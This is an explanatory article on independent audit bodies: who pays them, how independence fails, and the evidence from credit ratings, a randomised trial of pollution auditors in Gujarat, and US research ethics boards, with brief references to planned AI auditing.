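# Independent audit bodies for high-impact technologies: who pays them, how independent they are, and whether they work

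## What an independent audit body is and what makes it independent

An independent audit body checks the conduct or claims of a company, laboratory, plant or state against a standard, using information that the public does not have. The most familiar examples are the accountants who examine a company's private books before shareholders rely on its published accounts. Other bodies do comparable work on nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines, factory emissions and experiments on people, and several governments and companies are now building audit bodies for artificial intelligence. The organisation being examined is the audited party, and whoever funds the audit body is its sponsor. Very often the audited party is also the sponsor, and much of the argument about audit bodies is about the consequences of that arrangement.

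Independent audit bodies exist because the people who build or run a dangerous technology know more about its risks than anyone outside. They cannot publish everything they know, because some details are trade secrets and others would help an attacker. An auditor sees the private material and gives outsiders a conclusion they can use. Legislators have often created this kind of oversight late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States made approval of medicines before sale compulsory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people. But industries sometimes want oversight. Aviation leaders championed the American Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. A careful firm also has reason to fear a careless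 rival. After contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

### Audits, evaluations and inspections

An evaluation measures some property of a system or an organisation, such as how much soot leaves a factory chimney or whether an AI model can write working malicious code. An audit compares evidence with a standard or a claim, and it usually covers the organisation around the system as well. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor at the factory would read the maintenance log and ask who calibrated the soot-measuring instrument before deciding whether the factory complies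 with its permit. The difference between an evaluation and an audit matters because a product can pass every test while the company behind it stores it insecurely or runs a different version in-house.

A government inspector can enter a site by legal right, and the agency can impose a fine or shut the site. A private auditor normally delivers a report and leaves others to act on it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes this a principle for AI auditors, whose findings should be "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers then decide how to use them. In practice, the term "auditing" is used more loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts inspections, evaluations and continuous monitoring as auditing. A government inspectorate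 also fits the broad definition of an audit body, although it has enforcement powers of its own.

### The conflict of interest in a paid audit

Suppose the law requires a factory to hire an approved firm to check its emissions every year, and lets the factory choose the firm. An auditor who reports a breach may lose next year's contract, and later ones, to a competitor, but can keep the client by repeating the measurement on a day when emissions are lower. Over time, strict firms lose business to lenient ones, even if nobody offers a bribe and every auditor started out honest.

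*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models this pressure with two payoffs. An auditor wants a company's reported number, r, to be close to her preferred value, X. Her payoff is −(r − X)² if she accepts the report and −π² if she rejects it, where π reflects how much she loses by rejecting it. She therefore accepts any report within a distance π of X. If X is 100, she accepts reports up to 102 when π is 2 and up to 120 when π is 20. A manager who profits from a high number and can guess her limit will report something close to it. The paper uses π to measure independence, with a higher π meaning a less independent auditor. The model assumes π rather than estimating it, so it does not show how large the effect is in real audits.

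Auditors also have a reason to be strict. They have a reputation to protect, because a certificate that everyone knows to be worthless is no use to a company that needs its customers' trust. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, has long sold certification on this basis, and Brundage and colleagues say its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. But this keeps auditors strict only if buyers care about the quality of the check and can find out about it. A company that needs the certificate only to satisfy a rule can hire the cheapest and most lenient auditor.

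An audit body is independent to the extent that neither the audited party nor the sponsor can choose it, withhold its funding, silence it or dismiss it because of what it finds. The opposite is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Money is the obvious cause of capture, but shared careers, friendships and assumptions can also cause it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

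Credit rating agencies show how costly this conflict of interest can be. They grade bonds and other securities by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. A rating is more a forecast than an audit, but like an auditor, the agency examines a seller's product for buyers who cannot examine it themselves. Before the crash of 1929, those buyers paid for ratings through subscriptions. In 1970 the agencies began charging the security's seller, or issuer, instead, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. By 2006 their revenue from issuers was nearly $5 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*.

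Banks in those years were bundling home loans into securities, including many loans to borrowers who were likely to default. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that failed to get an AAA rating from one agency could take the same package to another. Investors relied on these ratings. From July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, downgraded the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk, and the market for the securities collapsed. The Senate investigators concluded that the inaccurate ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

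Mary Schapiro, shortly before she became head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, told senators that payment by issuers was at the heart of the conflict problem, according to Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies*. The subcommittee's investigation attributed the rating failures partly to this conflict, through the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks, but also to inaccurate models and too few staff to monitor old ratings. Federal rules added to the demand for high grades by restricting certain institutions to buying investment-grade securities.

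Issuers had been paying credit rating agencies for more than three decades before the 2008 collapse. Earlier, when investors paid, the agencies still failed to foresee the fall in bond values that began in 1929. The 2008 collapse is therefore good evidence that issuer payment is dangerous, but weak evidence about how much difference another arrangement would have made. Congress did little to find out, since its 2010 reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, left issuer payment largely alone (Insurance Journal, 2011).

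### Five questions to ask of any audit body

Oversight bodies vary a great deal. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) examined ten cases and found no single design that suits every technology. The same five questions can still help identify a given body's strengths and weaknesses.

1. Who appoints the auditor and assigns the work? An auditor who hopes for reappointment will try to please whoever reappoints. Stein and colleagues put it compactly: auditors whom the audited party selects have a reason to be lenient, while auditors whom a public body selects have a reason to do good work.
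2. Who pays, and for how long? A sponsor that must renew the money every year can object to a finding without ever mentioning it.
3. What may the body see, and what may it publish? An auditor who depends on documents the company has picked out is checking the company's own account. Kalkar and colleagues propose that auditors be free to report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company cannot pass by withholding records.
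4. What follows when the body finds a fault? The answer may be a fine, a closed plant, a lost licence, a public embarrassment or nothing at all.
5. What evidence shows that conduct changed? Reports and meetings are evidence of activity. Cleaner chimneys, or errors that a company corrected because of an audit, are evidence of effect.

### Ways to pay

The second question has a handful of standard answers.

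- Fee per audit: the audited party pays the auditor for each job, as companies generally do for their annual accounts.
- Levy: a rule sets a compulsory charge on the whole industry, much as American drug makers have since 1992 paid fees that fund the government's review of their products.
- Pooled fund: several audited parties pay into one pot, and a third party assigns the work and pays the auditors.
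- Yearly government money: a legislature votes a budget for the body and can cut it the following year.
- Trust or endowment: a donor hands a capital sum to trustees, irrevocably in the stricter versions, and the body lives on the capital or on its investment returns.

An annuity is a promised series of yearly payments that needs no yearly approval. It can be built on several of these, and its cost depends mainly on its length and on interest rates.

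A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order an outside review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself. The firm pays either way, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. When the regulator appoints the reviewer, the company that creates the risk still covers the cost but cannot shop around. Funding from many contributors, however, does not protect an auditor's independence if those contributors can leave. Clothing brands that have signed the International Accord, an agreement on factory safety, jointly pay for its inspections and other work on a sliding scale, but each brand decides for itself whether to sign.

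### When governments audit and when private firms do

Stein and colleagues tried to explain why some industries have government auditors and others private ones. They compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American:

- airworthiness certification of civil aircraft
- approval of medical software
- authorisation of radio devices
- audits of companies' annual reports
- credit ratings of securities
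- cybersecurity of nuclear plants
- cybersecurity of defence contractors
- cybersecurity of the power grid
- the European Union's rules for large online platforms

For each regime, the paper identifies who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors. It then scores the industry as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) on factors such as how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how costly it is to verify a claim and how sensitive the information is.

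Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average score, 2.66, and aviation scored 2.43. Radio devices and company accounts scored lowest, at 1.43. Public bodies did more of the auditing where stakes, secrecy and market concentration were high. In aviation, they take part at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government judges only the auditors, partly because there are far too many devices for officials to test. The paper's rule of thumb, based on this pattern, is to use public or publicly appointed auditors where an audit is critical in this sense, and to choose whichever type is more efficient elsewhere.

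This describes who does the audits, but not whether they work. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness directly, but assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's conditions. Their indicators are also rough. For example, they used the number of Google News results to measure public concern. Two of the nine cases show these limits. Credit ratings averaged only 1.5, and the paper rated the potential harm to outsiders as low because its example of a financial disaster was a technical failure at a large retail bank, not a collapse like that of 2007 and 2008. Aviation has heavy government involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

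Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision for AI. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that it is safer not to concentrate all oversight in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their reasons may still be sound, but neither those reasons nor the nine cases are measurements.

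### Why success is hard to see

Whether disasters become rarer is a poor test of a safety auditor when the technology seldom fails catastrophically. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A decade without a disaster is therefore likely whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 (probability 0.990) or 1 in 100 (0.904).

An audit body that cut the risk of disaster tenfold would have almost the same record as one that failed to reduce it. Someone who initially thought the higher and lower risks equally likely would, after ten years without an accident, be about 52 per cent confident that the risk was the lower one. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 325 years without an accident. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, because it is nearly ten times as likely in a decade at the higher risk, but that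 evidence would come too late to prevent the disaster.

Risk is easier to estimate from past failures when many similar sites exist. A hundred comparable plants accumulate a thousand plant-years in a decade. If each plant had a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, the chance of no failures in that decade would be below 1 in 20,000. A new technology controlled by a few companies provides no such sample, and its risk may change from year to year.

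The alternative is to measure something closer to the auditor's work. The most useful measure is the share of false passes, meaning the proportion of cases reported as compliant that were in fact violations. Measuring this requires a second check by someone with nothing to gain from the result. Researchers used such checks in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat to determine the effect of a change in auditors' pay. Another method is to slip simulated cases into auditors' routine work without telling them, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend for AI evaluators. Near-misses are also worth counting because they often precede an accident.

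These measures can mislead. A rise in reported faults can mean that a plant has got worse or that its auditor is looking harder. A low share of false passes is only as useful as the standard the auditor checks against. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing its product. An auditor could confirm that claim with perfect accuracy without protecting anyone.

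## A randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Between 2009 and 2011, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new audit system and left the rest in the old one, so the new rules were the likely cause of any large difference that appeared later. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that auditors in the new system told the truth far more often and that the plants they audited cut their pollution.

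### How plants used to hire their auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Its inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits, and in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

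The court foresaw a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and fresh certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that submitted no report.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told the economists before the trial that the audits were unreliable. The board thought them useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

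The audits were also suspiciously cheap. Plants in the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At the prices plants reported, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. In a separate report to one of the trial's funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit business, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

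### What the new system changed

The economists drew their sample from small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked 633 plants that seemed to be subject to the audit rule, assigned half at random to the new system, and then removed the plants that turned out to be exempt, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old. The new system ran in 2009 and 2010.

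Plants in the new system had to use the auditor assigned to them. Certified audit firms volunteered for the work, and the economists randomly assigned plants to each firm in proportion to its number of teams.

The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whether the plant passed or failed. This was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.

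Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These repeat readings, called back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could not audit these plants, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

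In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the economists calculated

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged d across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the back-checks.

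Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, measures how much oxygen microbes consume to break down the waste in a water sample. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, the back-checks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 29 at a plant where the college measured 191 would have a d of (29 − 191)/203, or about −0.8.

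The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

### How the economists established true emissions

Back-checks in only the new system could not show how much auditors in the old system misreported, so near the end of the second year the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of plants in both groups. The auditors in the old system had no warning that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay or the board's view of them.

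From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Most of these teams came from the same colleges. This final survey provides a measure of the plants' emissions that does not rely on the auditors' reports.

One weakness in comparing audits with back-checks is that auditors made appointments, while the colleges arrived unannounced. A plant could have run its filters only during the auditor's visit, which would make an accurate low reading look false. But auditors also made appointments in the new system, where they reported far more violations. Temporary clean-ups therefore cannot explain the difference between the two systems, though they may account for some of the gap between audit and back-check readings within each.

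### What the auditors reported

The pattern is clearest for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, with 73 per cent in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent of the plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

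The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. If plants had been cutting emissions just enough to comply, both would have bunched there, so the auditors were probably inventing numbers. A reading slightly under the limit keeps the client out of trouble without attracting attention. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a routine pass cost less than measuring.

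Under the new system, the share of particulate readings in the narrow band fell from 73 to 39 per cent. According to the back-checks, the true share was 14 per cent, so false reporting continued on a smaller scale.

Across all air and water pollutants combined, 56 per cent of back-check readings in the old system were within the limit, but auditors reported a share about 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, and by 19 points when the economists adjusted for the kinds of plants that had failed to submit reports.

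These figures suggest that at least a third of the readings that auditors reported as compliant in the old system were really violations, compared with at least about 8 per cent in the new system. The true shares could be higher because a false alarm at one plant offsets a false pass at another in the totals. For the same reason, the 80 per cent figure describes the fall in net over-reporting of compliance, and false passes themselves may have fallen by less.

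Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both the old and new systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one. This is the trial's best evidence that the incentives mattered, and that the new system did not just attract more honest firms.

### What the plants did

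In the final survey, pollution at plants in the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. The fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, describes a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air pollution.

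The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The estimated reduction was close to zero across the cleaner three-quarters of the pollution distribution, then grew steadily to more than half a standard deviation among the worst polluters. None of the estimates at individual points in the distribution is statistically significant, but the pattern fits the way the board punished violations. Honest reports put mainly the heavy polluters at risk of severe penalties. Plants emitting less than one and a half times the limit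 received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit.

This also explains why legal compliance barely improved. The worst plants polluted less, but most still exceeded the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

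About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, despite the threat of closure. Among plants that submitted reports, the estimated cut in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. The economists suggest that especially dirty plants in the old system avoided scrutiny by not reporting, which would make the reporting plants in that group look cleaner than the group as a whole.

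A parallel experiment gives some idea of how much follow-up matters. The regulator more than doubled inspections at a random set of plants, from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues found that it issued these plants more citations and closure warnings but hardly any more of its costly penalties, and that pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the new audits, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the new audits work better than extra inspections.

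The new audits probably cost little compared with the damage they prevented. Duflo and colleagues put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". They priced the pollution using the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters, which may not reflect the harm in Gujarat. Their estimate of what plants spent on cleaning up was also incomplete.

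### Which part of the reform worked

Plants in the new system got all its parts together. The sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the higher fee, the back-checks or the accuracy bonus.

Reported pollution in the new system fell gradually during the first year as the plants cleaned up. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. The economists take this as evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus's start date was not random, and they had also just shown auditors their scores for the first year's readings. Learning that their readings were being scored may have affected the auditors as much as the bonus did.

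Near the end of the trial, auditors in the old system reported more accurately soon after a surprise back-check at one of their clients. The economists treat this as tentative evidence that the checks worked even without a bonus. Extra income alone is unlikely to explain the trial's results, since audit firms that worked in both systems had the same extra income whichever plant they were auditing.

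Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business, even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor who is paid too little will skip the laboratory work. The argument is persuasive, but it comes from reasoning about incentives, not from the trial's results. A regulator that copies only the random assignment should not expect the same 80 per cent improvement.

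The trial tested what happens when someone other than the plant chooses and pays the auditor, but not whether a regulator can collect the money from the industry. The economists had raised the central pool themselves, so the plants in the new system did not pay for their audits. Duflo and colleagues proposed charging the plants, as the board already did for its own sampling, and making it an offence not to pay.

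Two years is also a short test. The economists warn that the colleges might eventually begin colluding with the auditors they check.

### Whether Gujarat kept the reform

The board adopted much of the trial's design. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the trial, says the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 that cited the study. The new rules provided for random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. From March 2015, according to J-PAL, software assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor regulators could decide who audited a particular plant. The plants paid a fixed fee for the audit.

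This system differed somewhat from the one that the economists had tested. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, describes random assignment and double-checking as only part of what the trial covered, and neither J-PAL nor 3ie lists an accuracy bonus among the rules that the board adopted. Both organisations also have an interest in showing that the research had influence. Their accounts establish that the board changed its rules, but they include no back-check results from the years since, which are needed to tell whether auditors have continued to report honestly.

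India has since adopted some of the same ideas nationally. On 29 August 2025, its environment ministry published rules for certifying private environmental auditors, for whom there had been no formal national criteria, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. The rules assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for exam candidates. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

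### Evidence from other industries

Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence from outside pollution control that supports the same conclusion, though most of it is not experimental. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business.

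Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages for hospital purchasing staff in Buenos Aires reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This supports the view that Gujarat's higher fee would have achieved little without the back-checks.

Gujarat has since tried relying less on visiting auditors. In Surat, 344 factories installed sensors that send live readings of their soot emissions to the regulator. Three of the four economists, with another colleague, then randomly placed half of these factories in a market for emission permits. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others, according to J-PAL. Since both groups had sensors, the difference measures the effect of the market, not of replacing auditors with sensors. But a permit market needs trustworthy readings, which the old audits could not have provided.

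### When there is no chimney to measure

The Gujarat method depends on a second team measuring the same thing a few days later and getting roughly the same answer. That works for soot or wastewater, but it is much harder when an auditor must judge whether a company's accounts are fair or its safety plan is adequate, because two honest and competent auditors can disagree. Paying auditors to agree with a checker could teach them to guess what the checker thinks.

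Some parts of such an audit still have right answers that a second team can check, such as whether the auditor interviewed the people named in the report, or whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Simulated cases can also test the auditor. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to check whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this impractical in Gujarat because it would have meant asking factories to pollute more. Putting a false entry in a set of records would be far easier.

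Random assignment also has drawbacks that were small in Gujarat. A pollution auditor can start work at a new plant in a day, but a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. This saves effort but gives the auditor and the client more time to grow close.

Random assignment is also less useful in a small industry. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If only three or four companies build a technology and only a few organisations can audit it, each auditor will soon audit the same company again. The auditor may also hope to sell that company other services, and a fixed audit fee does not prevent this. Duflo and colleagues note that large auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator, given the recent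 record of auditing and credit ratings in the United States.

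## Ethics boards for research on people

An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve most studies on people before they start, and it can refuse. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured what factories had already released. Few other audit bodies have a veto like this. In the United States, federal regulations give IRBs this power, whereas the ethics boards that some technology companies have created for themselves don't get their powers from such regulations.

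The two kinds of American ethics board have different weaknesses. A university that runs its own board appoints the people who judge its research. A commercial board is separate from the university, but the drug company whose trial it reviews usually chooses and pays it.

### How the boards began

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began a study of how syphilis develops. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis did not get it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health grants for research on people to set up a review board. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts this history in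 its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

The Act also created a commission to identify the ethical principles that should guide such research. Its Belmont Report of 1979 named three: respecting people's right to decide for themselves, protecting them from harm, and distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule, for research they conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Some privately funded research, such as a study of a new surgical technique, falls outside both sets of rules.

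Edgar and Rothman (1995), in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, trace the boards to the 1960s, when a series of scandals alarmed officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published details of 22 ethically dubious studies, most of which he had found in journals that crossed his desk. The officials feared that Congress would cut research funding, so they acted first and chose local committees, the least intrusive form of regulation available. They justified letting teaching hospitals appoint their own auditors by assuming that the hospitals' scientists would care more about good science than about the hospitals' finances.

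### How a review runs

A researcher sends the board a detailed plan of the study, called a protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not review studies in which they have a conflict of interest.

To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that:

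- the study's design keeps the risks to participants as low as it can
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge
- the researchers will choose participants fairly
- participants will learn enough about the study to give informed consent
- the researchers will protect participants' privacy

A majority of the board's members must meet to consider any study with more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. A single experienced member can approve many safer studies, and some research, such as anonymous surveys, needs no review.

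The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If it approves a riskier study, it must review the work again at least once a year, and the researcher must report changes and unexpected problems between reviews. The federal regulations, HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), also allow an approval to be suspended or ended.

A university cannot legally overturn its ethics board's refusal to approve a study, so on paper the board is very independent. Edgar and Rothman describe a researcher who was notoriously casual about consent. His board insisted that one of its members be present whenever he obtained consent from a participant, and the delays were so onerous that he left the institution within months.

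But the university decides who sits on the board, for how long, and whether to reappoint them. Members judge colleagues they will keep working with, and many will need approval for their own research. A powerful professor can quietly hold up the promotion of a member who causes trouble. Edgar and Rothman also observed that boards spent much time on the wording of consent forms but rarely checked what researchers actually told patients. They thought the boards had transformed research for the better, but that the improvement depended more on the conscience of volunteers than on the rules.

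### The rise of commercial boards

For years, unpaid academics did most of the ethics review with little federal supervision. That changed after a volunteer died in a study at the University of Rochester in 1996 and Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Between 1998 and 2002 the federal health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their board. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. IFP cites the sociologist Sarah Babb, who argues that the boards then shifted from protecting participants towards protecting their institutions from penalties.

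Meanwhile, a market for reviews was growing outside the universities. The first independent board opened in 1968. In 1981 the FDA extended its review requirement to trials outside institutions, such as those in doctors' private offices, where there was often no board to ask. Drug companies were also funding more research, and by about 1989 they spent more on clinical trials than the NIH's entire budget. Independent boards charged a fee for each review and worked fast. Once the boards were profitable, private equity firms began buying and merging them.

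GAO found that independent boards handled 25 per cent of research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, although they made up only 2 per cent of the country's roughly 2,300 active boards. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting research at universities and hospitals. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92 per cent of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44 per cent of all the research in GAO's data.

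### The case for and against paying for review

Commercial boards are faster than boards at research institutions. Two commercial boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two at research institutions said it took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to give a reliable average, but a gap is likely because commercial boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, while university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs.

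IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. A body with a veto can do harm by blocking or slowing good research as well as by approving bad research. The people who die waiting for a treatment are much harder to identify than a volunteer who dies in a trial.

An outside board is also more independent of a powerful investigator. In the Gelsinger case, the lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. The university depended on that company for substantial research funding and had waived parts of its own conflict-of-interest policy. IFP notes that the oversight bodies consisted largely of the university's own faculty.

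The main argument against commercial boards is that a strict board can lose clients to a lenient one, which was also the main argument against Gujarat's old audit market. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to approve it quickly, to satisfy a client. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a policy brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, attributes a similar concern about private equity to GAO itself, but GAO was reporting what experts had told it.

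The companies that run these boards may have conflicts of interest beyond the fees they collect. They may also sell advice on designing trials, and their investors may own shares in firms whose products are being tested. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample bar business staff from serving as members. This helps keep sales concerns out of board meetings, but the company still depends on repeat business from its clients. Federal rules do not require boards to manage conflicts of this kind.

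Distance from the university also has a drawback. Four of the five institutional boards in GAO's sample routinely visited research sites or had their institution's compliance staff do so, compared with two of the six independent boards. A board that never visits relies on the researchers, or the company behind the trial, to report problems.

### An undercover test

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested the ethics board system with forged documents and fake companies (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*, testimony to Congress).

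The investigators invented an implant to help women heal after surgery. It resembled several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. They sent a deliberately vague protocol to three real independent boards, along with a forged medical licence and a CV for a fictitious researcher.

One board approved the study by seven votes to none, after asking for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and it did not check the FDA's online database. In its minutes, it described the device as "probably very safe". The manager of the second board worried that the device could cause infection or even sepsis, and a member of the third called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence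 or CV.

The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised it with the promise of "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The federal health department added the board to its register. It then accepted the board as the reviewer for the fake device company, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information on these applications was true. Three department employees were handling about 600 forms a month.

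The test shows that a company refused by two boards could still find a third to approve the same plan. This doesn't mean that a third of all boards would approve a dangerous study, because the investigators picked three that seemed to require less initial paperwork. They also tested no university boards, so the result cannot show whether commercial boards are worse. The board that approved the plan agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies, and later closed.

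### Who checks the boards

Two federal agencies inspect the boards. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the health department, averaged seven, reaching less than 1 per cent of its boards annually. Three or four of OHRP's roughly 21 staff worked on compliance. It did not make its first routine inspection of an independent board until 2022, when it found violations.

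The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4 per cent of its inspections overall and in 7 per cent of those at independent boards. This is weak evidence that independent boards are worse, since the FDA does not choose boards at random and inspects some because of complaints. The most common problems in its warning letters were poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures, and a board without these problems could still make bad decisions.

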